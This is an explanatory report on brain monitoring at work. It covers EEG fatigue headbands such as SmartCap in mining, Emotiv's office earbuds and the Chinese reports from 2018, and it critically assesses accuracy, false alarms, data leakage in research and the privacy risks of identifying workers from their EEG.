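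After pretraining, the researchers replace the decoder with a simple classifier. They first train only the classifier, then adjust the rest of the network as well using a method called LoRA, which adds small sets of trainable numbers to limit how much the original model changes. They tested REVE on ten tasks, including sleep staging and detecting stress from mental arithmetic, but not detecting fatigue at work. A company would still need fatigue labels to turn REVE into a fatigue monitor, with all the problems described above.

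It is less clear what such a model learns from all those hours. *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models* (Maye-Lasserre, Nguyen and Simidjievski, 2026) compared 23 pretrained model configurations with untrained copies of the same networks. Pretraining helped considerably with sleep staging and clinical tasks. But when the researchers also gave both versions classic measurements, such as the power at each frequency, pretraining's average advantage almost disappeared.

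They then pretrained a small version of REVE on scrambled EEG. The scrambling preserved the power at each frequency and the relationships between electrodes but destroyed the shape and timing of the waves. On average, this model did as well on later tasks as one pretrained on real EEG. This suggests that filling in missing signal mostly teaches a network a richer version of what band powers already measure. That may be enough to detect drowsiness, which changes those powers. But a vendor's mention of a "foundation model" is not evidence that its product detects anything beyond what they measure.

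Other developers are changing the training exercise. *SpecBraM* (2026) trains the network to predict the band power of the hidden patches instead of their exact waveform, much of which is unpredictable. *EEG-JEPA* (2026) trains it to predict an abstract representation of the signal, because a network that must reproduce every voltage may also learn to reproduce noise and muscle activity.

*Bidirectional Temporal Dynamics Modeling for EEG-based Driving Fatigue Recognition* (2026) compared a purpose-built network with several EEG foundation models on the SEED-VIG and SADT datasets, and concluded that performance did not directly follow from a model's size or depth. Results still varied widely between people whose data had not been used in training.

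## Where are brain sensors and brain-computer interfaces used at work?

The clearest evidence of brain monitoring at work comes from mining, where some haul-truck drivers wear EEG headbands that warn them, and then their employers, when they are at risk of falling asleep. Evidence from other workplaces is weaker. Several large companies have tried EEG technology with their staff, but its manufacturer calls those projects experiments. The best-known reports of mass monitoring come from China in 2018 and rely largely on statements by companies and researchers involved in the projects.

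### The SmartCap LifeBand

Wenco, a Canadian mining-technology company owned by Hitachi Construction Machinery, bought SmartCap Technologies' assets in 2021 and now sells SmartCap's EEG headband, the LifeBand. *Smart digital systems for improving workers’ safety and health* (2024), a case study from the European Union's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), is the most detailed public account of the headband's use. EU-OSHA does not name the product, but its description matches the LifeBand, including the 2021 purchase by a mining company.

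The case study is only partly independent. A public agency commissioned it, but the researchers acknowledge collecting limited information from the workplaces that installed such systems. It is good evidence of how the product works and what the seller advises, but weaker evidence of what happens to the people who wear it.

The band weighs 44 grams, runs on a battery and clips into a hard hat, baseball cap or turban. It sends its results over Bluetooth to a phone or a display in the cab, and an app sends them to a cloud service. Remote mines can use site Wi-Fi or, in some cases, a satellite link. According to Equipment World's *How SmartCap keeps workers awake*, monitoring continues even without network coverage.

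The driver sees the score first. Level 1 is maximum alertness, and level 4 is the driver's last chance to deal with the problem alone, for example by taking a break. If the driver stays at level 4 for two minutes, the system sends an alarm to the employer, who decides what to do next. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 1.3 kilometres in that time. The scale also has a level 5, for someone who is clinically asleep, but the display never shows it because, according to EU-OSHA, no user will ever reach that level. That assumption is optimistic, since the device is meant for people at risk of falling asleep.

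Supervisors and managers can receive alarms by text message or email, and they can see much more than emergencies through LifeHub, a dashboard that works in any web browser. Wenco says LifeHub makes all the fatigue data available centrally and that the system helps companies identify "risk-prone operators". Companies that manage their vehicles through Geotab can receive alerts there too, and Waste Today's *SmartCap Technologies fatigue app available on Geotab Marketplace* lists "individual profiling" among the features.

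The system also tracks location, and a manager can view vehicles and fatigue results on a satellite map. Wenco says the GPS data covers public roads as well as the mine, and can help identify where people get tired on "regular commutes". Some mines have used the data to change road design, signs and rosters, which could benefit every driver. But if a driver wears the band on the way home, the employer also gets a record of part of their private life.

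Wenco states that the data is "owned by the customer", which is the company that buys the system, not the driver who wears it. That phrase describes the commercial arrangement and doesn't settle the driver's rights under privacy law.

EU-OSHA reports that the app sends the cloud service only the band's serial number and the fatigue level, and that the link between serial number and name is kept in a separate secure environment. A hacker who broke into the cloud service would find fatigue levels but no names. This safeguard does much less to protect drivers from their employer, which can match the serial numbers to names.

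Scores linked to workers' names can also reveal health problems. EU-OSHA reports that 4% to 7% of a workforce typically accounts for 75% of all risk events. In a mine with 200 drivers, that would be 8 to 14 people. The employer could identify these drivers from their scores, and some of them may have sleep apnoea or another condition that needs treatment.

Some workers refuse to wear the band or wear it incorrectly because they fear what the industry calls "get tired and get fired". The developer encourages employers to promise in writing that they will not use the system against staff. It also identifies the most resistant workers and tries to win their trust through frequent conversations and training. EU-OSHA recommends that developers avoid using the algorithm to measure performance and build in mechanisms to prevent other uses, but it doesn't describe any existing mechanism that would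 stop a manager from looking up a driver's scores before a disciplinary meeting.

The clearest example of compulsory use dates from 2012, when one of the first customers required operators of its 83 haul trucks to use the headband system. Alarms went to a central control room, where staff could intervene. Probably well over 83 people were affected, because mines often run trucks in shifts. EU-OSHA says fatigue incidents fell to almost zero, but it doesn't name the company, give the number of incidents or compare the fleet with one that had no headbands. The mine also added the device to an existing fatigue programme, so other measures may have contributed.

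The extent of the LifeBand's use outside mining is harder to establish. EU-OSHA says employers use it mainly in mining, trucking and other work with heavy equipment, but also describes extensive use in shipping, aviation and rail. On an older website, SmartCap Technologies lists cars, ships and trains, and suggests the device could protect someone flying a jumbo jet. Neither source names an airline or railway that uses it.

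### The figure of 5,000 companies

In a press release about the 2021 sale of SmartCap, Wenco (2021) said that the headband had "over 5,000 users globally", which would normally mean people rather than companies. The press release is the likely origin of the claim, common in writing on workplace surveillance, that more than 5,000 companies use SmartCap.

The larger claim appears in Duke Magazine's *The extent of employee surveillance is greater than you know*, an article Farahany wrote before her book *The Battle for Your Brain* came out in 2023. She wrote that more than 5,000 companies worldwide had adopted the technology, but gave no source. Her sentence describing the product closely matches the press release, and both contain the phrase "oncoming microsleeps that create safety hazards". It seems likely that "users" became "companies", though Farahany may have had another source.

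If 5,000 companies each had 50 drivers wearing the band, SmartCap would have 250,000 users, 50 times the number in the press release.

Others have since repeated the figure of 5,000 companies, but no independent evidence supports it. Harvard Gazette's *We should be fighting for our cognitive liberty, says ethics expert* (2023) repeated it when reporting on a talk by Farahany, and Gelman's *Your Brain Clocks In* (September 2026), an article on workers' compensation, cited her book for it. EU-OSHA and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Workplace surveillance tools* (2026) both describe the product but do not give a number of customers. The figure of 5,000 users is the seller's own count, and Wenco did not explain whether it included people who had tried the band once.

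### Earbuds and headphones in the office

Emotiv, a San Francisco company, designed its MN8 earbuds for desk workers. Emotiv's *The real future of work* describes two sensors inside the ears, four reference electrodes behind them, and motion sensors that track balance and head movements. Software estimates the wearer's stress and attention. The wearer can also use the earbuds to listen to music or join a call, so colleagues may not realise they are recording brain activity.

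Emotiv has named several large customers. *How EEG tech aids workplace wellness* (Nayak, 2022), an article on Emotiv's website, describes a partnership with the German software company SAP that began in 2018, and joint studies with the property firm JLL that used Emotiv headsets to examine where and how employees could be more productive and look after their health. The article quotes Ben Hamley, who led JLL's work on the future of offices in the Asia-Pacific region, calling the partnership "a natural fit". A quotation from a named executive at a named customer is better evidence than an anonymous success story, although Emotiv published this one in its own marketing.

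These projects appear to have been limited. In 2026 Kim Old, Emotiv's chief commercial officer, told reporters that the company's projects with SAP, Dell and JLL were experiments, according to LAist's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* SAP tried to tailor training to employees' brain activity, Dell tried to personalise breaks, and JLL looked at whether office layouts affected performance. The two accounts don't give the number of participants or the results, or explain whether JLL's managers could see individual scores.

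Dell needed a score for each person to personalise breaks, but JLL could have compared layouts without individual scores. Farahany writes in Duke Magazine that Focus UX, the system SAP and Emotiv built, shares feedback about mental load, stress and attention with managers as well as employees. If so, the manager who writes an employee's annual review could see when that employee was stressed or inattentive.

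Emotiv says it has rules against this. Privacy International's *Emotiv claims brain monitoring will make workplace more efficient*, which summarises a 2020 report by Vice, says that all clients sign agreements not to use brain data to reward, punish or fire employees. Old also told reporters that Emotiv opposes "covert or coercive workplace surveillance". But the agreements are between Emotiv and employers, so employees may never see them and may be unable to enforce them. Emotiv also has a reason to appeal to managers. In a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, California's union federation quoted Emotiv marketing that links a worker's "true mental and cognitive state" to a better return on investment.

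Emotiv's website still offers two-channel EEG earbuds in 2026. In a disclaimer there, Emotiv says it intends its products for "research applications and personal use only", which is hard to reconcile with marketing them as a way to improve workplace safety and productivity.

Neurable, a competitor, makes brain-tracking headphones and aims much of its marketing at individuals. Its website features an anecdote about a "night owl" who scheduled important work for the hours when her brain was ready and increased her creative output by 400% in six months, but doesn't explain how creative output was measured. According to Supercar Blondie's *Neurable CEO says brain-tracking headphones could change how we work forever*, the company is also working with the US Department of Defense to put sensors into hearing protection, where they could detect possible brain injuries from blasts. Soldiers may be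 less free to take off that equipment than office workers are to take off headphones.

Other vendors have looked for business customers. Elinfonet's *Are You Ready for Workplace Brain Scanning?*, which carries an article from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, describes commercial pilot projects in offices, factories, farms and airports. Farahany also points to Lockheed's CogC2, a system for assessing mental workload across a team. The passages she quotes describe what a buyer could do with the system, so they show how it is marketed but not that any particular employer uses it.

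### The Chinese reports

The 2018 South China Morning Post article *‘Forget the Facebook leak’* described brain monitoring in Chinese workplaces on what it called an unprecedented scale. Sensors in caps and helmets reportedly sent brain signals to software that looked for fatigue, loss of attention, and emotions such as anxiety and rage. Most later accounts still rely mainly on this article, so it matters who made each claim.

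| Organisation | Reported use | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou Zhongheng Electric | Production workers wore caps, and managers used the data to adjust breaks and the pace of work | The company |
| State Grid Zhejiang Electric Power | A programme that began in 2014 raised profits by about 2 billion yuan (US$315 million) | An official overseeing the programme |
| Ningbo Shenyang Logistics | New employees trained in virtual-reality headsets with brain sensors and made fewer mistakes | A manager |
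| Neuro Cap, a project at Ningbo University | More than a dozen factories and businesses adopted the system, and managers sent some workers home or moved them after a warning | The newspaper for the number of businesses, and a professor at the university for the managers' response |
| Deayea, a Shanghai technology company | Drivers on the Beijing–Shanghai high-speed railway regularly wore caps that could sound an alarm | The company that made the caps |

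The article names the organisations and several of its sources, so it is more credible than a rumour. But the people describing the benefits were mostly running or selling the systems. The State Grid official refused to give further details and offered no comparison that would separate the effect of the caps from other influences on the provincial company's profits, such as electricity demand and prices. The company had roughly 40,000 employees, but the newspaper did not report how many wore a cap.

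A version of a 2018 Verge article on the site The Verge Today loses that distinction, attributing both the 40,000 workers and the profits to Hangzhou Zhongheng Electric and describing all 40,000 as monitored. The same article questions whether Zhongheng's programme was real and argues that the technology for "emotional surveillance" did not yet exist. MIT Technology Review's *With brain-scanning hats, China signals it has no interest in workers’ privacy* also doubted that the caps worked, because the relationship between EEG signals and emotions was unclear. Infosecurity Magazine's *Feeling Down?* quotes MIT Technology Review's judgment that claims of effectiveness were "almost certainly being embellished".

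Those objections are strongest against emotion detection. An alarm for a dozing train driver is more plausible, because drowsiness changes brain rhythms in ways that researchers have studied for decades. Workers may have worn the caps even if the readings were inaccurate, and a manager who believes a false warning can still send someone home.

Some later accounts state the claims more firmly without adding evidence. Deayea said train drivers wore its caps regularly, but in a Wall Street Journal interview that appears in Kanebridge News' *When Your Boss Is Tracking Your Brain*, Farahany said drivers were "required" to wear them. In 2026, LAist wrote that a Chinese power company had "reportedly" sent employees home after warnings from sensors in their hats. In the 2018 article, the Ningbo professor described that practice, but the State Grid official did not mention it.

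The Star's *Chinese scientists build factory robot that can read minds* (2022) reports that a team at China Three Gorges University built an industrial robot that monitored a co-worker's brain and muscle signals to predict what the person needed. The team claimed 96% accuracy. The robot and the worker assembled a complex product together, but the article describes a research system, not one that a factory had adopted. It is unclear whether the companies in the 2018 article expanded or dropped their programmes.

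### Working through a brain-computer interface

Some people use an active BCI to do their job. Cognixion, a company in Santa Barbara, makes an augmented-reality headset with brain sensors for people with conditions such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which progressively paralyses the body. According to LAist, users can message colleagues in Slack and write emails in Outlook using head movements, eye movements and brain signals. This could help someone who can't use a keyboard keep their job. LAist doesn't say how many users are employed.

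Implants could serve the same purpose. Santa Clara University's *The brain is the next platform* describes a 2023 study in which a woman with ALS used a brain-to-text implant to communicate at close to the speed of natural conversation. It also mentions Synchron, whose implant avoids open-brain surgery by reaching the brain through a blood vessel.

Cochlear implants, which more than 700,000 people use worldwide, are the neural implants that employees are most likely to have already. They ordinarily send signals into the nervous system, stimulating the auditory nerve to provide a sense of sound, so they do not give an employer a record of the wearer's mental state.

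Muscle-sensing wristbands are closer to being ordinary office equipment. Meta has begun connecting its Neural Band to smart glasses, and workers with full hands or limited movement might prefer small finger gestures to a mouse. But the band is a consumer product, and its potential use at work doesn't show that employers have adopted it.

The data an employer receives depends on where the signals are processed. If the headset or wristband converts them into commands, Outlook needs to receive only the finished email, as it would from a keyboard. Software on a company computer might also record how long the email took and how many corrections the writer made. But if the device sends its raw recordings to an account the employer controls, a headset that an employee uses to choose letters could also produce a fatigue score, which would turn an active BCI into a passive one without any change to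 the hardware.

A worker who depends on the device is less free to object to monitoring. An office worker can take off brain-sensing earbuds and keep typing, but someone who communicates through an implant would have to stop communicating.

### How many workers wear them?

Nobody has published a reliable count of workers whose employers monitor their brains. The available numbers measure other things, such as headset sales. Emotiv has claimed to have sold nearly 100,000 headsets in more than 120 countries, but its customers include researchers, software developers and people who track their own brain activity. Some headsets may have had many users, and others may not be in use.

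Surveys of workplace surveillance don't show how many employers use brain sensors. Farahany cites one in which 78% of employers with remote or hybrid staff admitted to using monitoring technology, but it covered tools such as email tracking and screen captures. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls a group of tools that includes neural sensors "increasingly common" in the workplace. It cites SmartCap as an example but doesn't estimate how many employers or workers use such devices. Gelman goes further, saying the technology is "already installed", and bases the scale of its use on the figure of 5,000 companies.

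A useful count would cover people whose employers received their brain data or scores during a particular period, but not employees who buy EEG headphones for themselves and keep the results private. It would also separate short trials from routine monitoring, and volunteers from people who had no choice. Compulsory use is especially hard to estimate. EU-OSHA describes a fleet of 83 trucks whose operators had to use the system, but gives no figure for how many employers impose the same rule today.

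## How accurate is brain monitoring outside the laboratory?

EEG scores can detect severe sleepiness in a laboratory. There is much weaker evidence that they work for new people on new days, and almost no good evidence that using them reduces accidents. Software could track one driver's tiredness closely but fail on the next driver, and even a score that worked for everyone would not prevent accidents if drivers ignored the alarm.

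### Does the score track sleepiness?

The most relevant independent test of a workplace product is now 15 years old. Rajaratnam and Howard (2011), in *Evaluation of the SmartCap technology*, reported their results to CRCMining, the Australian organisation that developed the algorithm. They limited 21 healthy volunteers to four hours in bed and the next day gave them the OSLER test, which uses a faint flashing light. A minute counted as severely sleepy if the volunteer missed four flashes in a row, which usually indicates a microsleep.

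SmartCap's average score reached level 4 in 94.7% of the severely sleepy minutes. This is the test's sensitivity, the share of real cases that a system detects. The score stayed below 4 in about 82% of the other minutes, which is the test's specificity, the share of non-cases that a system does not flag.

Those percentages come from a small sample. Only 23 recordings were usable, and CRCMining had used 12 of them to train the software, which left 11 for the test. The percentages are consistent with 304 minutes of data, including 19 severely sleepy minutes, of which the software caught 18. If it had caught one fewer, its sensitivity would have been 89%. When the researchers also counted minutes with four misses that were not in a row, the software caught only about two-thirds of them.

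The test conditions also favoured the device. The volunteers sat semi-reclined and barely moved, and the researchers left out people whose signal was poor for most of the session. CRCMining corrected an error in the algorithm after seeing a first comparison with the OSLER results, though it said it had not used the test data to do so. The report does not state whether the 11 test recordings came from different people than the training recordings. Rajaratnam and Howard recommended testing the device in the field.

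The University of Chile assessment that Bongers circulated in 2015 partly tested accuracy in the field. The Chilean mining company Codelco requested it, and the researchers examined fatigue scores from one Codelco mine and from Rio Tinto. Scores were higher at night, as expected from the body clock, and signal problems affected less than 20% of readings. But the researchers compared the scores with the time of day, not with a separate test of each driver's alertness. Scores that are right on average for a night shift can still be wrong for many of the people on it. Two night-shift operators had clearly different scores, and the researchers could not tell whether one was more tired or just had different brain waves.

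SmartCap's own staff have acknowledged that accuracy is hard to validate in the field. In *A method for external validation of fatigue monitoring technologies*, Bongers called external validation the main problem with the products themselves and noted that no standard method existed for doing it in the field. Bongers and Fisher (2016) wrote that a mine running a trial can do very little to assess accuracy formally. EU-OSHA reports that universities have independently validated the headband but gives no accuracy figures.

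Evidence for sensors around the ear is more mixed. In *The evaluation of cEEGrids for fatigue detection in aviation*, van Klaren, Maij and colleagues (2024) tested staff at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, where the researchers also work. Participants wore ten gel electrodes around each ear and took a ten-minute reaction test before and after a normal workday, once after ordinary sleep and once after getting up three hours early. In the 12 people with usable EEG data, alpha power rose at several electrodes after the short night and a day's work. But theta power did not change, and no electrode's readings correlated with reaction speed or with how sleepy people said they felt. The sensors detected a difference between groups of recordings, which is much easier than measuring how tired one pilot is. The participants also sat still for the test, so it is weak evidence of how well the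 sensors would work on someone walking around a warehouse.

Very few studies have tested simple EEG devices on manual workers. *Simultaneous detection of physical and mental fatigue using limited-channel EEG* lists studies of oil workers, construction workers, equipment operators and tower crane drivers, each with 12 to 16 participants. Most of these studies compared the EEG with the workers' own ratings of their fatigue. *Smart Wearable EEG Devices*, a 2026 review, found moderate to substantial agreement between many wearables and clinical recordings in identifying sleep stages, but sleeping people produce far less muscle noise than people at work. Schneegass and colleagues judge that consumer devices are still much worse than medical-grade ones at assessing mental states.

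*Evaluating Electroencephalogram-Based Predictive Model for Drowsiness Measurement to Reduce Accident Risk* describes a somewhat larger trial, with 40 people, funded by the French company Physip and France's national research agency. The trial finished recruiting in May 2025, and the analysis is still in progress, according to the published protocol.

### New people and new days

Many published accuracy figures are too high because of how researchers divide their data. Suppose they cut each driver's session into one-second windows, shuffle them, train a model on half and test it on the rest. Most test windows then have a close neighbour in the training data, recorded from the same driver a second or two earlier. According to *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026), such neighbours share slow drifts in the signal, changes in electrode contact and the brain's background state. This problem,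 called data leakage, means the model can match a test window to its neighbours and give the same answer without learning anything about fatigue that applies to other people.

The shortcut is even simpler in studies of illness, because each participant either has the disorder or does not. A model that recognises the person can get the diagnosis right without detecting any sign of disease. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* examined 63 such studies and found only 17 that clearly avoided the problem.

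*The Effects of Individual Differences, Non-Stationarity, and the Importance of Data Partitioning* measured how well fatigue detection works on people whose data wasn't used in training. The researchers used recordings from 12 people in a driving simulator. Five minutes from early in each drive were labelled normal, and the last five minutes, after the driver reported fatigue, were labelled fatigued. An earlier team had mixed segments of everyone's recordings together for training and testing, and reported 96.8% accuracy. The researchers rebuilt and tuned that team's neural network and got 91% with mixed segments. They then trained it on 11 drivers and tested it on the twelfth, repeating this for each driver. Accuracy fell to 54%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing, since half of the segments were labelled fatigued.

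The mistake is common. The same publication cites a review of 108 studies that built models for use across people. Only 23 of those studies tested their models on people who were not in the training data. *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (2025), which compared more than 100,000 trained models, also recommends splitting the data by person unless the model is meant only for people it was trained on.

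Newer models do better on drivers they weren't trained on, but still lose a lot of accuracy. In *DeltaGateNet*, Yip, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their network on both driving datasets described earlier, SEED-VIG and SADT. *SE-Driven Dynamic Convolution for Adaptive EEG-Based Driver Fatigue Detection* describes another network tested on SEED-VIG.

| Test | Accuracy on people in the training data | Accuracy on new people |
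|---|---|---|
| 12 simulator drivers, two states | 91% | 54% |
| SADT, two states (Yip and colleagues) | 96.8% | 83.2% |
| SEED-VIG, three states (Yip and colleagues) | 81.9% | 55.6% |
| SEED-VIG (*SE-Driven Dynamic Convolution for Adaptive EEG-Based Driver Fatigue Detection*) | 97.4% | 85.4% |

The two SEED-VIG results for new people are 30 percentage points apart, so an accuracy figure means little unless the vendor also explains how it selected, labelled and divided the recordings.

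Researchers' choices about which data to include can make the task easier than it is in real driving. In *Calibration-Free EEG-based Driver Drowsiness Detection with Online Test-Time Adaptation*, the researchers looked through the recordings and removed segments with obvious blinks. They labelled a moment alert only if the driver's recent reaction times were less than 1.5 times their reaction time when alert, and drowsy only if they were more than 2.5 times as long. Moments in between got neither label. A headband in a truck has to produce a score for those moments too, and they may be when a warning would be most useful.

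Foundation models, which learn from thousands of hours of unlabelled EEG, have not solved the problem. In *OmniEEG-Bench*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten of them on predicting the eyelid-closure measure in SEED-VIG for people outside the training data. They froze each model and trained only a simple final layer. Eight models had an R² below zero, which means their predictions were worse than giving everyone the average value every time. The best scored 0.08, where 1 is a perfect score.

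Yet for eight of the models, the predictions correlated with the true values at between 0.43 and 0.56. This suggests that the models often tracked the rise and fall of a new driver's drowsiness but got its overall level or range wrong. Calibrating the software to each driver might correct some of these errors, but it would require keeping a personal baseline. Adjusting the whole model might also help, since doing so changed the rankings considerably across the benchmark's other tasks.

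Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*, give a more favourable picture of EEG tasks in general. They ran more than 20,000 evaluations of 30 foundation models and 25 conventional ones, and the foundation models outperformed the conventional ones on most tasks. But increasing the pretraining data fiftyfold, from 600 to 30,000 hours, improved average performance on unseen people by only 4.2 percentage points. Pretraining also helped least when labels were scarce, with an average benefit of 0.4 points using 2% of the labelled training data and 8.2 points using all of it. Fatigue datasets are small, so a fatigue product may benefit less from pretraining than the overall results suggest.

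In one benchmark, Lu and colleagues found that larger models tended to rank higher, but in the other, Chen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from size. Neither comparison isolates the effect of size, because the models also differ in design and training data.

Even a model calibrated to one driver may be less accurate on a different day, when the band may sit differently and the driver may have had more coffee. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* recommends testing on separate blocks or sessions for this reason. Researchers can't use SEED-VIG to test how well a model works for the same driver across days, because Yip and colleagues describe one continuous drive of about two hours per person. A model trained on the first hour may do well on the second but still fail on a different day.

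### Who gets the wrong score?

Validation studies often leave out the people whose scores are most likely to be wrong. Rajaratnam and Howard screened out volunteers with medical conditions. None of van Klaren and colleagues' participants reported a neurological disease, a sleep disorder or medication that could affect sleep. Those choices make sense in a small experiment, but an employer that requires every driver to wear a band will be monitoring some who have epilepsy or sleep apnoea, or who take prescribed sedatives.

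Benzodiazepines, a common class of sedative, could make drivers look more alert to SmartCap than they are. The drugs tend to increase beta activity. SmartCap's formula divides slow-wave power by beta power, so more beta activity lowers the result, which SmartCap reads as greater alertness. This is an inference from the formula, and nobody appears to have measured the size of the error in SmartCap users.

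The exclusions matter even more because, as EU-OSHA reported, a few workers produce most of the alarms. Some of these workers may have an undiagnosed sleep disorder, while others may have unusual brain waves. An employer can't use a validation study of healthy volunteers to determine which explanation is more likely for a particular driver.

Hair may also make errors more likely for some people than for others. Electrodes need good contact with the skin, so thick or tightly curled hair can worsen recordings from the top of the head. Forehead bands and sensors around the ear mostly avoid this, though a forehead band picks up more muscle noise. The Chilean researchers single out chewing gum as a problem because it causes continuous noise.

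There is also little information on how accuracy varies with age and sex. According to EU-OSHA, the SmartCap developer's dataset covers both sexes and ages from 16 to 95. That is better than training on students alone, but it does not guarantee equal accuracy across groups, and neither EU-OSHA nor the Monash and Chilean reports give error rates for any group. Schneegass and colleagues list the baselines of neurodivergent people as an open question. For example, an attention score could be misleading for someone with ADHD if the developer set the normal range using people without it.

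### Why most alarms can be false

Most alarms can be false when drowsiness is rare, as the Chilean researchers' example showed. Suppose a driver's shifts produce 1,000 windows, the driver is drowsy in 10 of them, and the system has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. That specificity is higher than SmartCap achieved in the Monash test.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsy | 9 | 1 | 10 |
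| Alert | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |

The system gives about 59 alarms, and 9 are right:

share of alarms that are right = 9 / (9 + 49.5) ≈ 15%

To make even half of the alarms right, the system would need a specificity of about 99.1%.

The Monash data show the same effect. The 304 minutes contained 18 correct detections and about 51 minutes in which the score reached level 4 without four consecutive misses, so roughly 74% of the alarms were potentially false. The Chilean researchers who calculated that percentage caution that the product combines several readings before it reports a level, so its error rate in a truck could differ. They add that some "false" alarms may have identified people who were close to falling asleep but happened not to miss four flashes in a row.

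For a warning buzzer, 15% may be acceptable. A false alarm briefly irritates the driver, or perhaps leads to a short break, while a missed microsleep could kill someone. But the number of alarms also matters. If each window lasts a minute, 50 false alarms in 1,000 windows is about three an hour. EU-OSHA warns that frequent false alarms can desensitise workers, who may then ignore a real one. A supervisor who has answered 50 false alarms may also stop calling drivers.

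A disciplinary record is different because each mistake does the worker lasting harm. If only 15% of alarms were correct, about 17 of every 20 entries would be wrong. A driver who was never drowsy would still collect about 24 alarms in an eight-hour shift if the software assessed each minute separately. Even that many alarms can all be mistakes if the software misreads that driver's brain in the same way every time, so repeated alarms from one device are not independent evidence.

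The alarm could still be a reason to check on the driver. If the manager radios them, offers a break and asks for a quick reaction test, this second check can catch some of the alarm's errors before they have consequences.

### Do the headbands prevent accidents?

No controlled study described here shows that brain-monitoring systems reduce accidents. The strongest claim is EU-OSHA's account of a mine where "incidents" almost disappeared after it made its haul-truck operators use such a system. The account has no comparison fleet, and it is unclear whether the incidents were accidents, near misses or alarms from the device itself.

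Accidents are rare, so before-and-after stories are unreliable. If a mine averages two fatigue accidents a year, about one year in seven will have none by chance alone. Employers are also more likely to buy headbands after a bad year, and the next year will often be better whether or not they buy them.

Other field projects are small. TimminsToday's *Wearables aiding mine truck drivers in battling on the job fatigue* describes a voluntary study in which 17 haul-truck drivers used brainwave wearables over ten day shifts and ten night shifts. The National Mining Association describes a pilot that monitored 20 to 25 operators per shift with SmartCap. Projects of this size can show whether people will tolerate a headband and when their scores rise, but detecting a change in accidents would require far more drivers or many more years.

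Users can still be enthusiastic. In *Fatigue/Distraction Detection Technology Use in the Australian Road Freight Transport Sector* (2020), a report for Australia's National Heavy Vehicle Regulator, industry participants called detection technology a "game changer" for safety. The technology includes cameras, and the report describes evaluation as being at an early stage. The participants' experience is useful evidence, particularly on whether alarms lead to helpful conversations, but it can't replace accident data.

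An accurate alarm may also fail to help. An old article in the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking quotes a warning that opening a window or turning up the radio gives temporary relief at best, and that only stopping to sleep is effective. Laurence Hartley, a professor who helped arrange the study described in the article, added that detection devices could make matters worse if drivers relied on them instead of managing their own fatigue. A driver who would have stopped at midnight might keep going because the display shows level 2. So the alarm's effect on accidents depends partly on whether the employer lets drivers stop without losing pay.

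A convincing trial would give headbands to randomly chosen crews, or introduce them at different sites in a random order, and count crashes and near misses the same way everywhere. It would also need to track other changes, such as new rosters or extra breaks.

### Cameras, reaction tests and rosters

Cameras that track the eyes and face are the main competitor to brain monitoring. NHVR (2019) reviewed the available products and concluded that camera systems offered users the most value because they monitor both fatigue and distraction in real time. It also found limited independent evidence that fatigue and distraction detection devices in general were reliable, and advised against using any of them as a stand-alone tool. Researchers have since tested cameras in trucks making ordinary deliveries. In Monash University's *World-first study tests distraction and fatigue in drivers*, Michael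 Fitzharris, one of the researchers, said the system detected drowsiness with "incredibly high accuracy", but this is not evidence that it reduced accidents.

Data leakage also affects camera research. *A Subject-Independent Temporal Framework for Behavioural Eye-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection* notes that many studies put images of the same driver in both the training and test data. Its own test used different drivers for training and testing, but included only four drivers.

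The Monash test compared SmartCap's score with missed flashes in the same minute, so it doesn't establish the seller's claim that EEG can predict fatigue while cameras only react to it. To demonstrate prediction, researchers would have to show that the score rises well before the person starts to fail, and earlier than a camera could detect a change in their eyes.

Reaction tests come closer to measuring what a safety manager cares about, which is whether a person can respond in time. The mine that tried SmartCap also gave operators a two-minute tablet test before and after their shifts. This kind of test needs no brain data, but it can miss a driver who is fine at 6 p.m. and exhausted at 4 a.m. *Predicting Fatigue of Haul Truck Operators Using Reaction Time* (2026) describes a smartwatch app that repeats short tests during the shift. These tests interrupt the work, and a worker can do badly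 on them for reasons other than fatigue, such as a sore hand.

Asking people how sleepy they are costs even less. In van Klaren and colleagues' experiment, participants rated themselves as significantly sleepier after the short night, although their ratings did not match the EEG readings. They had nothing to lose by being honest, unlike a driver who expects to lose a shift for admitting to being tired.

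Better schedules address the cause of fatigue. The Chilean report describes mathematical models that estimate fatigue from how long people have been awake, how much sleep they have missed and the time of day. It describes them as useful for planning working hours but questionable for judging one person, because people differ in how much sleep they need and when they are most alert. SmartCap's field data showed more fatigue at night across the group, as these models already predict. An employer that only wants to improve its roster may therefore learn much of what it needs from the hours people work, without collecting anyone's brain data. A sensor could add information when one driver has slept badly despite a reasonable roster, but the evidence is weakest for individual scores of this kind.

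## What else can AI infer from a worker's brain data?

Software can often identify which member of a known group an EEG recording came from, and it may detect signs of some illnesses. It cannot read a truck driver's thoughts. The experiments that come closest mostly use large scanners or surgical implants, and they depend on volunteers who help train the software.

### Who is wearing the headband?

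Brain waves differ from person to person, which makes fatigue scores less accurate and also makes people recognisable. Muhaimin and Nagarajan (2026), in *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG*, used recordings from 54 people who had each done two sessions of imagining movements. They trained software on the first session and tested it on the second. With 20 electrodes, the best method matched a single trial to the right person 90.8% of the time, compared with 1.85% for guessing.

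A person's EEG pattern can stay recognisable for months. *Bridging Privacy and Utility* (2025) cites a test in which software still recognised 12 people from ten seconds of EEG almost a year later. Stopczynski, Greenwood and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy for Personal Neuroinformatics*, describe early work that identified people with 80% to 100% accuracy from only two electrodes and a few minutes of signal. These groups were small, though, and a headband on a moving worker would give a noisier recording.

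Picking someone out of a known group is also easier than naming a stranger. In *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026) asked brain-imaging researchers to rate that likelihood on a scale of 1 to 5. Raw EEG got a 3 for singling a person out and a 2 for re-identification, which means linking the recording to a name. Few people's brain recordings are publicly available under their names, so an outsider usually has nothing to match a recording against.

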